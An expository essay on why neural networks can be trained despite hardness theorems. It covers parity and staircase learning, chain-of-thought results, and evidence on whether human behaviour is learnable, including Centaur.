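*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) gives a simple argument for why very large networks are easy to fit. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least as many nodes as there are training examples, and we fix all the earlier weights at random values. Matching the labels then means solving one linear equation per example, with at least as many unknown weights as equations. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 hidden nodes, a laptop can solve the resulting 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns in well under a second.

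Livni and colleagues expected networks this large to overfit, matching the training examples but predicting new ones badly. But they suspected that training gets gradually easier as networks grow, and they tested this on smaller networks. They used a random network with 60 hidden nodes to label random inputs of 150 numbers each, then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden nodes on these labeled examples. Even the smallest could fit the labels perfectly with the right weights, but the larger networks reached a low error much faster.

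Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much large networks can fit. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one. The results below are for training without regularisation (the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting).

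| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still memorised almost all of the training labels with unchanged settings, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

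At these sizes, finding weights that fit the data is not the obstacle that Blum and Rivest's theorem suggests. But a good fit doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. Inception fit both the true and the random training labels perfectly, yet it classified 86% of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels and 10% after training on the random ones. The sample-size formula for programs of K bits doesn't explain the better result. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up 53 million bits, so the formula would require about 260 million examples to guarantee 86% accuracy.

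*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels are evidence against the idea that the network can in effect represent only simple rules, which would make K much smaller than it looks. A network limited to simple rules would have failed to fit those labels. The networks can represent rules that merely memorise the data, but when the labels are real, training usually finds a rule that also works on new photographs.

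### Sparse parities and gradient descent

Developers train nearly all networks by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. The examples influence the weights only through these averages.

Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes learners of this kind. The learner can ask for the average of any quantity over the data, such as how often the label is 1 when bit 7 is 1, but it never receives individual examples. Each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ.

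Such learners do badly on parity functions of uniformly random bits. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3. The parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 matches it on exactly half of all inputs, and so does the parity of bits 8, 9 and 10. A guess with two of the three bits right therefore scores no better than one with none right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains how this limits learning when the label is the parity of k bits out of n. Each query with tolerance τ can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² different parities, so a learner that makes T queries needs T/τ² to be at least proportional to nᵏ. At a fixed tolerance, this is about as slow as trying every set of k bits.

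Elimination avoids this limit when the labels are clean, because it uses individual examples rather than averages. Gradient descent can avoid it too, but only with an artificially designed network and very precise gradients.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network to learn parities of k bits out of n, with k of 2, 3 or 4 and n of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable step size, every kind reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Training time grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, close to the limit for statistical query algorithms. In further runs with n up to 40, the exponent increased as n grew. A four-layer network learned a parity of 7 bits out of 30, one of about 2 million possible sets, within 500,000 steps.

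In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then quickly rose to 100%. Barak and colleagues found that the weights improved steadily throughout. To see how, we write each bit as +1 or −1, so a parity is the product of its bits. Multiplying a parity of k bits by one of its own bits cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a parity of k + 1 bits.

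A hidden node can start with equal weights on 31 bits and switch on when most of them are +1. The first change in each bit's weight depends on how the node's state correlates with the label times that bit. If the label is a parity of 4 bits, multiplying it by one of those bits leaves a parity of 3, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a parity of 5. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter parity, so the correlation has a magnitude of 0.005 for the relevant bits and 0.0006 for the others. The relevant weights grow slightly faster as a result, long before the accuracy improves. The learner needs at least 50,000 examples to detect this difference reliably, and at least 5 million for a parity of 6 bits.

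The networks also found the relevant bits when 49% of the labels were wrong, so they were not carrying out Gaussian elimination. Practice agrees well with theory on this problem. Networks learn parities of a few bits with about the predicted amount of computation, while parities of many bits remain infeasible to learn. Because of the long plateaus in training, a flat accuracy curve is weak evidence that a network is learning nothing.

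### Staircase functions

The cost falls sharply when parts of a rule can be detected by themselves. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two rules that depend on the same four unknown bits out of d, again written as +1 or −1:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Gradient descent needs about d³ steps to learn the product, but only about d steps to learn the sum. When d is 100, that is a million steps versus a hundred, ignoring constants. In the sum, z₁ correlates with the target by itself, so the network learns it first. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes the second bit easy to detect, and learning the second bit does the same for the third. Theorists call a sum like this a staircase function.

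Abbe and colleagues measure how well a rule fits this pattern by its leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. In z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the terms add 1, 2 and 4 new bits, so the leap is 4. They conjecture that training takes about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1.

One example is a rule that depends on 14 of 100 input bits. Its four terms are the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The network learned them in that order, and its error fell in four drops separated by plateaus. The hardest term added only five new bits, so learning it should take about d⁴ steps, where d is the number of input bits, or 100 million steps if we ignore constants. By the same formula, learning the product of all 14 bits without the shorter terms would take about 10²⁶ steps.

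The general conjecture remains unproved. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks that learn a certain class of rules from Gaussian inputs through a modified form of gradient descent. For random bits, they also have to exclude some rare combinations of coefficients. In both cases the inputs are independent of one another, unlike the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence.

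In these examples, the easier terms are part of the target itself. Training data that spell out the steps of a calculation can help in a similar way.

### Simplicity in data and in networks

These results matter in practice only if natural tasks have parts that a learner can detect separately. A common argument is that they do because nature and language are compositional, since letters form words and words form sentences, but a formal version of this property is too broad to explain why networks learn some functions and not others. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes this version, in which a function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables. Deep networks can represent such functions efficiently, but every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, including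 AES encryption. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also warns that gradient descent may fail to find a solution that a deep network can represent efficiently.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for a more specific match between data and networks using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Random data almost never have a short description. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most one in 500,000.

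To show that real labels are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress them. One can store a dataset's labels as a compressed network plus the information needed to correct its predictions. For CIFAR10 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, this took much less space than listing the labels.

They then tested whether networks tend to learn simple rules even outside the domain they were designed for. They trained a small convolutional network on records of airline delays, advertising clicks and other subjects, treating each number as a pixel. Neighbouring "pixels" had no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions about images did not help. The network still predicted new cases well, and a mathematical bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

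Language models showed a similar bias toward simplicity. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas, and the effect was stronger in larger versions. One of the simpler sequences was 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced repetitive sequences such as 0000000000 far more often than irregular ones, so at least part of the bias comes from the design of the network. Training on text strengthened the bias.

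This is better evidence about inductive bias than the no-free-lunch theorems provide, but it has two weaknesses. A network that predicts labels better than chance will always compress them if there are enough, so the compression results partly follow from the fact that networks learn these data sets. A rule with low Kolmogorov complexity can also be hard to find, as AES with an unknown key shows. The GPT-3 experiments used formulas small enough for the researchers to list them all, so they show a preference for very simple rules but don't show how networks treat short rules that are hard to find.

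### Theories of why training succeeds

Most theorems about successful training still cover networks with only two or three layers. Two papers from January 2026 go further by assuming hierarchical data.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and Lee, 2026) studies artificial data from a random grammar, in which each symbol expands into a group of simpler symbols, level by level. It proves that a deep convolutional network can efficiently learn to recover the label from ordinary pairs of inputs and labels. The proof trains one layer at a time, which works because, under the paper's conditions, the label carries a clean signal about the features each layer has to learn. Similarly, a network can learn the longer terms of a staircase once it has learned the shorter ones.

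In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) instead assumes that every example comes with many labels. Some are simple functions of the input, and each of the others is a simple function of simpler labels. The labels for a photograph might range from "this pixel is red" through "curved line" to "leaf". Daniely proves that gradient descent, applied layer by layer, can learn all the labels in polynomial time without information about which labels depend on which. Given suitable labels for the intermediate steps, a network can learn any function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. These functions include ciphers, which Daniely thinks are probably intractable to learn from the final outputs alone.

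Daniely, who earlier helped prove several hardness results for learning, suggests that the internet supplies such a hierarchy. People have described a huge number of things online, from very simple to very complex, and each description reveals a little about how the brain works. In a simplified model, the brain is a layered circuit and each label is a majority vote among a few randomly chosen neurons. With enough labels, a learnable hierarchy almost certainly exists in this model.

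This proof requires several million labels per layer on every example when each layer has 1,000 neurons, votes are among three neurons and inputs are arbitrary 1,000-bit strings. Daniely acknowledges that real training examples usually come with only one of the labels that apply to them. The theorem identifies a kind of structure that would make human behaviour learnable, but nobody has measured whether the internet contains enough of it.

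### Two readings of the gap

One explanation for the gap between the theorems and practice is that the theorems are about finding a perfect fit, a minimal network or a method that works on every distribution, and engineers need none of these. If those requirements cause most of the difficulty, training should keep working on new kinds of data without a special design for each. Larger networks should also be easier to train, and lasting failures should be rare outside problems designed to be hard, such as ciphers.

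The other explanation is that training works only on tasks with favourable structure, and that researchers have mostly worked on such tasks. If so, training should also fail on some natural tasks, those where the outcome depends on many factors jointly and no smaller group of them helps predict it. On these tasks, accuracy would stay flat for a long time, and each additional factor would multiply the computation needed by roughly the number of candidate factors. A larger network would help little, but labels for intermediate features would help a great deal. Progress would therefore be fastest on tasks where people have left detailed records of how they do them.

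Blum and Rivest's theorem fits the wrong-problem explanation well. Larger networks avoid the hardness in their proof, and Zhang and colleagues found that such networks can fit even random labels. The limits on statistical queries are harder to dismiss, because they apply to the training method engineers use and correctly predict roughly how long that method takes to learn small parities. Under these limits, success does depend on the structure of the task.

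The two explanations therefore differ mainly over how many useful tasks contain a large leap. Barak and colleagues leave open how much language and programming tasks involve parity-like searches. Well-known benchmarks can't settle this, because researchers have more reason to publish results on tasks where training works. A better test would start from natural tasks on which training has stalled. If larger networks and more of the original data didn't end the stall, but labels for a few intermediate features did, the missing structure was probably the obstacle.

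## How intermediate steps change what can be learned

A hardness theorem about learning assumes that the learner gets a particular kind of data. In most of the theorems so far, the learner sees only inputs paired with final answers. If the data also include the intermediate steps, or if the learner can ask questions, some of the hardness results no longer hold.

### A parity of 100 bits, with the working shown

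Suppose each label is the parity of a hidden subset of 100 input bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible subsets. If the training data contains only inputs and labels, with no intermediate steps, Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, and ordinary gradient descent is slow even when every label is correct.

Now suppose the hidden set has 64 bits and each example shows the working. The first 32 steps give the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the next 16 combine those results in pairs, and so on until the 63rd step gives the answer. The learner isn't told which values go into each step, but each step is the parity of two values that appear earlier in the example, so the learner can try every pair, about 547,000 over all 63 steps. A wrong pair matches its step in half of all examples, so 40 examples will almost certainly eliminate every wrong pair.

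Wrong labels also no longer make the set hard to find. If a random 10% of the values in the working are wrong, the right pair still matches its step at least 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a wrong pair, and 1,000 examples are plenty to tell the two apart.

### Theorems about supplied steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that neural networks can benefit in this way. They append the steps to the input and train a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict each next item. During training they always give the network the correct earlier steps, even where its own predictions were wrong, a method called teacher forcing. In use, the network has only its own predictions of the earlier steps, but its error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of its error rates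 on the individual steps. If each of 63 steps goes wrong 0.01% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 0.63% of the time.

When the training data include the intermediate steps, a wide enough network learns the parity of d/2 hidden bits out of d in a number of updates polynomial in d, whereas gradient descent on the full data without the steps needs exponentially many. Like Daniely's later theorem about hierarchies of labels, the positive result extends to every function that a polynomial-time program can compute, including ciphers. The steps are then the values of the gates in a circuit that computes the function.

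They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the parity task. With 32 input bits and no intermediate steps, it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps. With the intermediate parities, it learned the task easily.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even a linear predictor, which chooses each next token from a weighted sum of the earlier ones, can learn any efficiently computable function if its training data contain the right intermediate steps. This works because each intermediate token can act as one gate in a circuit. Without intermediate tokens, a linear predictor can't compute even the parity of two bits. In an experiment, a small network without attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens) learned to multiply four-digit numbers from text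 that spelled out every step. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4.

The working has to be detailed, however. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity, and proves for parities that a learner can make do with fewer steps only if each step is harder to learn. The table shows the effect for 64 hidden bits out of 100:

| Values combined in each step | Steps in the working | Candidate sets for the first step |
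|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 4,950 |
| 4 | 21 | 3.9 million |
| 8 | 9 | 186 billion |
| 64 | 1 | 2 × 10²⁷ |

An explanation that skips most of the steps may therefore be of little use to a learner, even if an expert could follow it.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. If we write bits as +1 and −1, multiplying a step by the two values it depends on always gives 1. For any other two values, the product averages about 0. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient update can detect this difference for all the steps at once. The proof relies on a layer, fixed in advance, that turns the average of two bits into their product. Kim and Suzuki also proved that without the steps, gradient methods fail when an adversary chooses tiny errors in the gradients,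 which makes that half of the comparison a worst-case result.

Training is harder when the network has to build on its own steps, because early mistakes spoil the later ones. Kim and Suzuki add a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry information, and prove that six updates are then enough for 64 relevant bits. But the training still compares each step with its correct value, so someone has to supply those values. In an experiment with 32 relevant bits out of 64, the network made no progress when trained on answers alone. When it was trained with steps, but without the filter or teacher forcing (giving it the correct earlier steps as input), it improved on the steps but its final answers stayed no better than guesses. With either the filter or teacher forcing, it solved the task.

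*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) considers the parity of the whole string, so there is no hidden set to find. It proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer on this task when given the intermediate steps. It also describes how to avoid this extra training by reusing a transformer that has learned to tell whether the first and last letters of a string match. That transformer has in effect learned the parity of two bits, and applying it repeatedly gives the parity of the whole string.

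### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Written steps also change what a transformer can compute, whatever its weights. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, perhaps 80, however long the input is, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. It therefore can't work through a chain of a thousand dependent operations in one pass unless the chain has a shortcut.

Theorists make this precise with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may check whether most of its inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer in one pass inside TC⁰. A shallow circuit can compute parity by counting the 1s, so the difficulty in the earlier example was finding the hidden set. There is probably no similar shortcut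 for tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps. No transformer can do this in one pass for series of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, and most theorists doubt that the two are equal.

A transformer that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, determined how much such writing helps for an input of length n:

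- If the number of steps grows only like log n, the gain is small. Under standard conjectures, the transformer still can't decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.
- If the number of steps is proportional to n, it can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, such as one that tracks the ball.
- If the number of steps is polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

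The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each new token records one move of the machine, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. The construction idealises the attention mechanism and slightly modifies a standard component. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also say that a polynomial number of steps is probably too many in practice. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, n² steps is a million and n³ is a billion.

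Layers and written steps can partly substitute for each other. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a result by Li and colleagues that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use written steps to solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

For any fixed polynomial number of steps, some problems in P need more. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that raising the number of steps from n² to n^2.01, for example, lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. Comparing transformers with Turing machines in both directions gives only a weaker result, in which the number of steps has to be raised to the ninth power. Le and colleagues sharpen it by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols, a standard trick they had to adapt so that the symbols did not disrupt the transformer's attention.

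### Sikka and Sikka's argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that language models cannot carry out tasks above a certain complexity. Whatever a prompt asks for, processing it takes about N² × d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the number of values that represent each token. They found that a small Llama model performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation. They conclude that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model will get it wrong or be right only by accident. They apply the same reasoning to AI agents, including those that check one another's work. Landymore brought the claim to a wider audience in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

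The argument holds for a single pass, which can't complete a task that needs more steps than the pass performs. But a model makes another pass for every token it writes, and Sikka and Sikka compare the computation in one pass with the computation needed for a whole task. Their first example is to list every string of k tokens that can be made from two tokens. For k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, which take 10,240 tokens to write, and the model makes a new pass for each token. For k = 100, there are 2^100 strings, too many for any computer to print.

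Their second example, matrix multiplication, takes no more computation than they assign to a single pass. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices by the school method takes a million multiplications. The prompt has to contain both matrices, which together have 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million.

The third example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker must compare it with every other route, of which there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. But a textbook method that builds up the best routes through increasingly large sets of cities takes only about 20² × 2²⁰, or 420 million, steps, which a computer can do in less than a second. As with SAT, an agent can use a program to do the search.

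Sikka and Sikka give two reasons why models that write out their reasoning would still face the limit. The first is that a single reasoning step might itself be too complex for one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction avoids this problem for every task in P, because it divides the computation into steps that one pass can handle. The second reason, that models may write far too few tokens, is stronger. Sikka and Sikka cite a finding by Apple researchers that reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and 20 take over a million, which is too many for most models to write out, although a program of a few lines can print them all.

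Sikka and Sikka also concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". Running one model many times adds computation in the same way. Their argument therefore sets only a limit for each budget of tokens and tools, and developers can raise the budget if they are willing to pay for it.

Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better answers, though. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) rejects the unqualified claim that written reasoning leaves a model's computational class unchanged, but notes that the steps may be false and that later computation may not use them. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that longer reasoning times usually went with lower accuracy, on tasks that ordinary programs solved perfectly in under a millisecond. This correlation is weak evidence that extra time does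 harm, because harder problems both take longer and cause more errors. The comparison with ordinary programs is better evidence, and it favours letting the model run code.

### Questions and rewards

A learner that can choose its own inputs can learn a parity without intermediate steps. It asks for the label of a string with a single 1, and the answer shows whether that bit belongs to the hidden set. For 100 bits, 100 questions are enough. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, the learner can ask about a random string and then about the same string with one bit flipped. The correct labels differ exactly when that bit is in the set, and comparing the two answers gives the right result 82% of the time. Fifty such pairs for each bit, or 10,000 questions in total, almost certainly identify the whole set. No fast method is known for learning large parities from random examples with the same noise.

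The standard definition of a pseudorandom function requires its outputs to stay unpredictable even to someone who chooses the inputs, and cryptographers believe that AES meets this standard. If they are right, some functions remain unlearnable even when the learner can ask for their outputs on inputs it chooses.

Another source of information is trial and error with a reward that a program can check, such as whether software passes its tests. Developers can use this to train a model to produce its own steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), researchers first got language models to write out their reasoning in 2022, by giving them worked examples or asking them to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to do this without being prompted. The article also reports doubts about how much of the resulting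 text is useful.

When a checker rewards successful attempts, nobody has to write out the steps, but the model must sometimes succeed for training to work. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. About one attempt in eight succeeds, which gives training something to reinforce. If the probability is 0.5, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. With a checker that graded every step, the model would need only about 40 tries, two for each step.

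The proven gains from such partial rewards are smaller. Wies and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Zhai and colleagues showing that, for one planning algorithm, rewards for sub-goals reduce the computation only in proportion to the number of sub-goals. A reward for the final answer adds no information if the data already contain the correct answers. For a parity, every wrong set of bits earns about the same reward, so trial and error gives no hint of the right set.

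### Whether AI-by-Learning covers these systems

Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a proof about "creating systems" with human-like or human-level cognition. Dr. Ingenia's method may use any kind of computation, but it learns about people only from random samples of situations and behaviours.

The formal problem covers finished systems that use tools, because the learner may return any efficient program, including one that writes and runs other programs. Its definitions also allow training on worked solutions, since a "behaviour" is a string of bits that could contain the working as well as the answer. But the proof gets its hard cases from distributions in which each behaviour is a single bit, with no working. A theorem about learning from explanations would need hard cases in which explanations are present but don't help.

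The problem leaves out questions and human feedback. Dr. Ingenia cannot choose an unusual situation and ask what a person would do in it, or show someone a response and ask whether it seems human, though real developers can do both.

A defender could try to extend the theorem to learners that ask questions, since pseudorandom functions are hard for those learners too. The extended theorem would have to assume that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption than the original proof needs. Guerzhoy's objection would also apply to it, because its hard cases would be ciphers.

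### Where the steps come from

The positive theorems assume that the steps already exist. Malach writes that the complexity of learning "did not magically 'disappear'", and warns that data with long sequences of steps may be costly or impossible to obtain. Generating the training data in his general theorem requires running a program that already computes the target function, and a developer who had such a program for human behaviour would not need to train a model to learn that behaviour.

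The AES cipher, for example, first combines the message with the secret key so that each bit of the result is the parity of a message bit and a key bit. Anyone who sees both the message and this result can work out the entire 128-bit key. Revealing this one intermediate step would make the cipher trivial to learn, so people who use AES don't publish it.

People have less reason to hide how they do most other things, and they have written out the intermediate steps for a great deal of arithmetic, proof and program code. These steps don't have to match what happens in the brain, because any correct chain of simple steps will do. But people cannot explain in such detail how they recognise a face or sense that a joke has gone too far. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few supplied steps could help about as much as the many steps in their theorem. Where explanations are missing, a learner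 can sometimes use answers to questions, or rewards, instead, provided that people answer consistently or a checker can recognise success. For a skill that nobody can explain or reliably grade, a learner has little more to work with than samples like Dr. Ingenia's.

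## Evidence on whether human behaviour itself is learnable

None of the theorems settles whether human behaviour, which is one particular distribution, is learnable. Some evidence comes from the existence of human minds, which a physical process must have produced. The rest comes from measurements of how closely trained systems imitate people.

### The argument from origins

In a 2026 workshop paper on scepticism about language models, Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks the mind is purely physical should be wary of calling human-level AI intractable. The Earth, a physical system, produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP, since some theorists already do.

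A simpler response is to deny that producing such organisms was intractable. Guerzhoy's dilemma also omits the possibility that evolution succeeded once, at one problem size, through an inefficient search with enormous resources. This would be consistent with intractability, which concerns how the required resources grow with problem size.

In a 2020 report on AI timelines, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation animal nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system performing about 10⁴ operations a second, over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons evolved, for a total of about 10⁴¹ operations. A data centre with a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 3 trillion years to perform that many.

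If finding a human-like mind takes 2ⁿ operations, evolution had enough computation for n = 136, while four months in that data centre would be enough only for n = 93. So evolution's success doesn't prove that engineers can repeat it. But engineers don't have to repeat the whole search, because they can design learning methods deliberately and train on records of human behaviour, which evolution couldn't do. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only a tenth of the weight in the forecast.

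Luck may also have played a part. Any observers will find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was, so we can infer little about the odds from our own existence. Guerzhoy mentions this selection effect as a possible explanation. If the odds were exponentially small, this explanation would require a vast universe. If each planet had a 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing human-level language, even 10²⁴ planets would almost certainly produce none.

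Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that although we could not have existed without our own ancestors, we could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so the selection effect doesn't explain those animals' intelligence. Their problem-solving abilities evolved largely separately from ours, which suggests that evolution reaches that level without extraordinary luck. This argument doesn't cover human language, which evolved only once.

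Patricia Rich, Mark Blokpoel, Ronald de Haan and Iris van Rooij raised a different objection in 2020. Some psychologists say people cope with intractable problems because evolution equipped them with suitable shortcuts. Rich and colleagues argued that finding such shortcuts can itself be intractable, so the explanation may only move the difficulty from the mind to evolution. They are right to warn against assuming that evolution finds solutions easily. But a worst-case result about adaptation has the same limitation as the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution had to succeed only in the environments that existed on Earth.

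### Valiant's model of evolution

Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning, proposed a model in 2007 for working out what evolution can achieve in a feasible time. An organism is a rule that says whether to respond under given conditions, and an ideal rule gives the best response every time. An organism's performance is the probability that it agrees with the ideal rule minus the probability that it disagrees. Each generation works as follows:

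1. The current rule produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant meets a limited number of random conditions, which give a rough estimate of its performance.
3. If any mutants do clearly better than the current rule, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the replacement is a rule that does about equally well.

A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process gets close to perfect performance in a polynomial number of generations.

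Suppose a plant should flower only when the weather is both warm and wet, whether or not it is windy. Each of these three conditions holds half the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Performance |
|---|---|
| Always flower | −0.5 |
| Flower when windy | 0 |
| Flower when warm | 0.5 |
| Flower when warm and wet | 1 |

Selection can reach the ideal rule in two steps, because each correct condition improves performance. If the plant should instead flower when an odd number of 50 particular conditions hold, the parity of any other set of conditions scores 0, so no mutant has an advantage until one uses exactly those 50. Valiant proved that parity functions are not evolvable.

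Everything evolvable in this sense is also learnable from statistical queries, the averages that gradient descent relies on. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to learning from approximate correlations alone. If human abilities evolved this way, they must have had useful intermediate stages, like the staircase functions that networks learn easily. But evolution's feedback was survival, while an AI developer has samples of behaviour, and an ability that was easy to build up through survival might be hard to learn from those samples.

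The genome also limits how much evolution can have built in. It has about 3.1 billion letters, or 6.2 billion bits. By the earlier formula, about 430 billion examples would be enough to choose among programs of that length with an error rate of 1%. The comparison is rough, because a program that behaved like an adult would also need what cells add when they read the genome and what the person had learned. It suggests that the amount of data is not the main obstacle, but it doesn't show how much computation the search would take.

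### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well a machine can learn to predict people. The researchers converted 160 psychology experiments into text, covering about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns which one pays better. The researchers trained the language model Llama 3.1 on data from 90% of the participants and called the result Centaur. They adjusted only added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the original ones. Training took five days on one chip.

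They then tested Centaur on the remaining participants and on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the participant's actual choice, converted from the average log scores in the paper. The cognitive models are formulas psychologists designed for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Cognitive models |
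|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. Its lead was largest in the task with three slot machines, but the cognitive model had been fitted to a task with two. The logical reasoning result is weak in absolute terms, though those questions have more possible answers.

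Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that the comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately. Their main criticism is that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. A model that predicts everyone will repeat their last choice will usually be right, but it may never switch when it generates its own choices.

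When Centaur made all the choices itself, it did much worse. In one task, the better of two slot machines became the worse one after 50 rounds. People normally switch within a few rounds, but in some runs Centaur never did. In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same task and found average scores and exploration close to those of people. The two evaluations used different measures, which may explain the disagreement.

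Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to answer "J" every time. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted only "J", but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did. It did worse than with the real instructions, so it had used them to some extent, but much of its success came from patterns in the choices. Centaur also has abilities that people lack. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, according to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, while people usually manage about seven.

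These are good reasons not to use Centaur in place of human participants. They are weaker evidence against learnability, because patterns in people's choices are part of human behaviour, and Centaur learned patterns that carried over to people outside its training data. Critics also object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that language models without Centaur's special training nearly matched it on one task, and warn against inferring a human-like mechanism from matching behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not they came from people. Both points may be right, but AI-by-Learning requires only matching behaviour.

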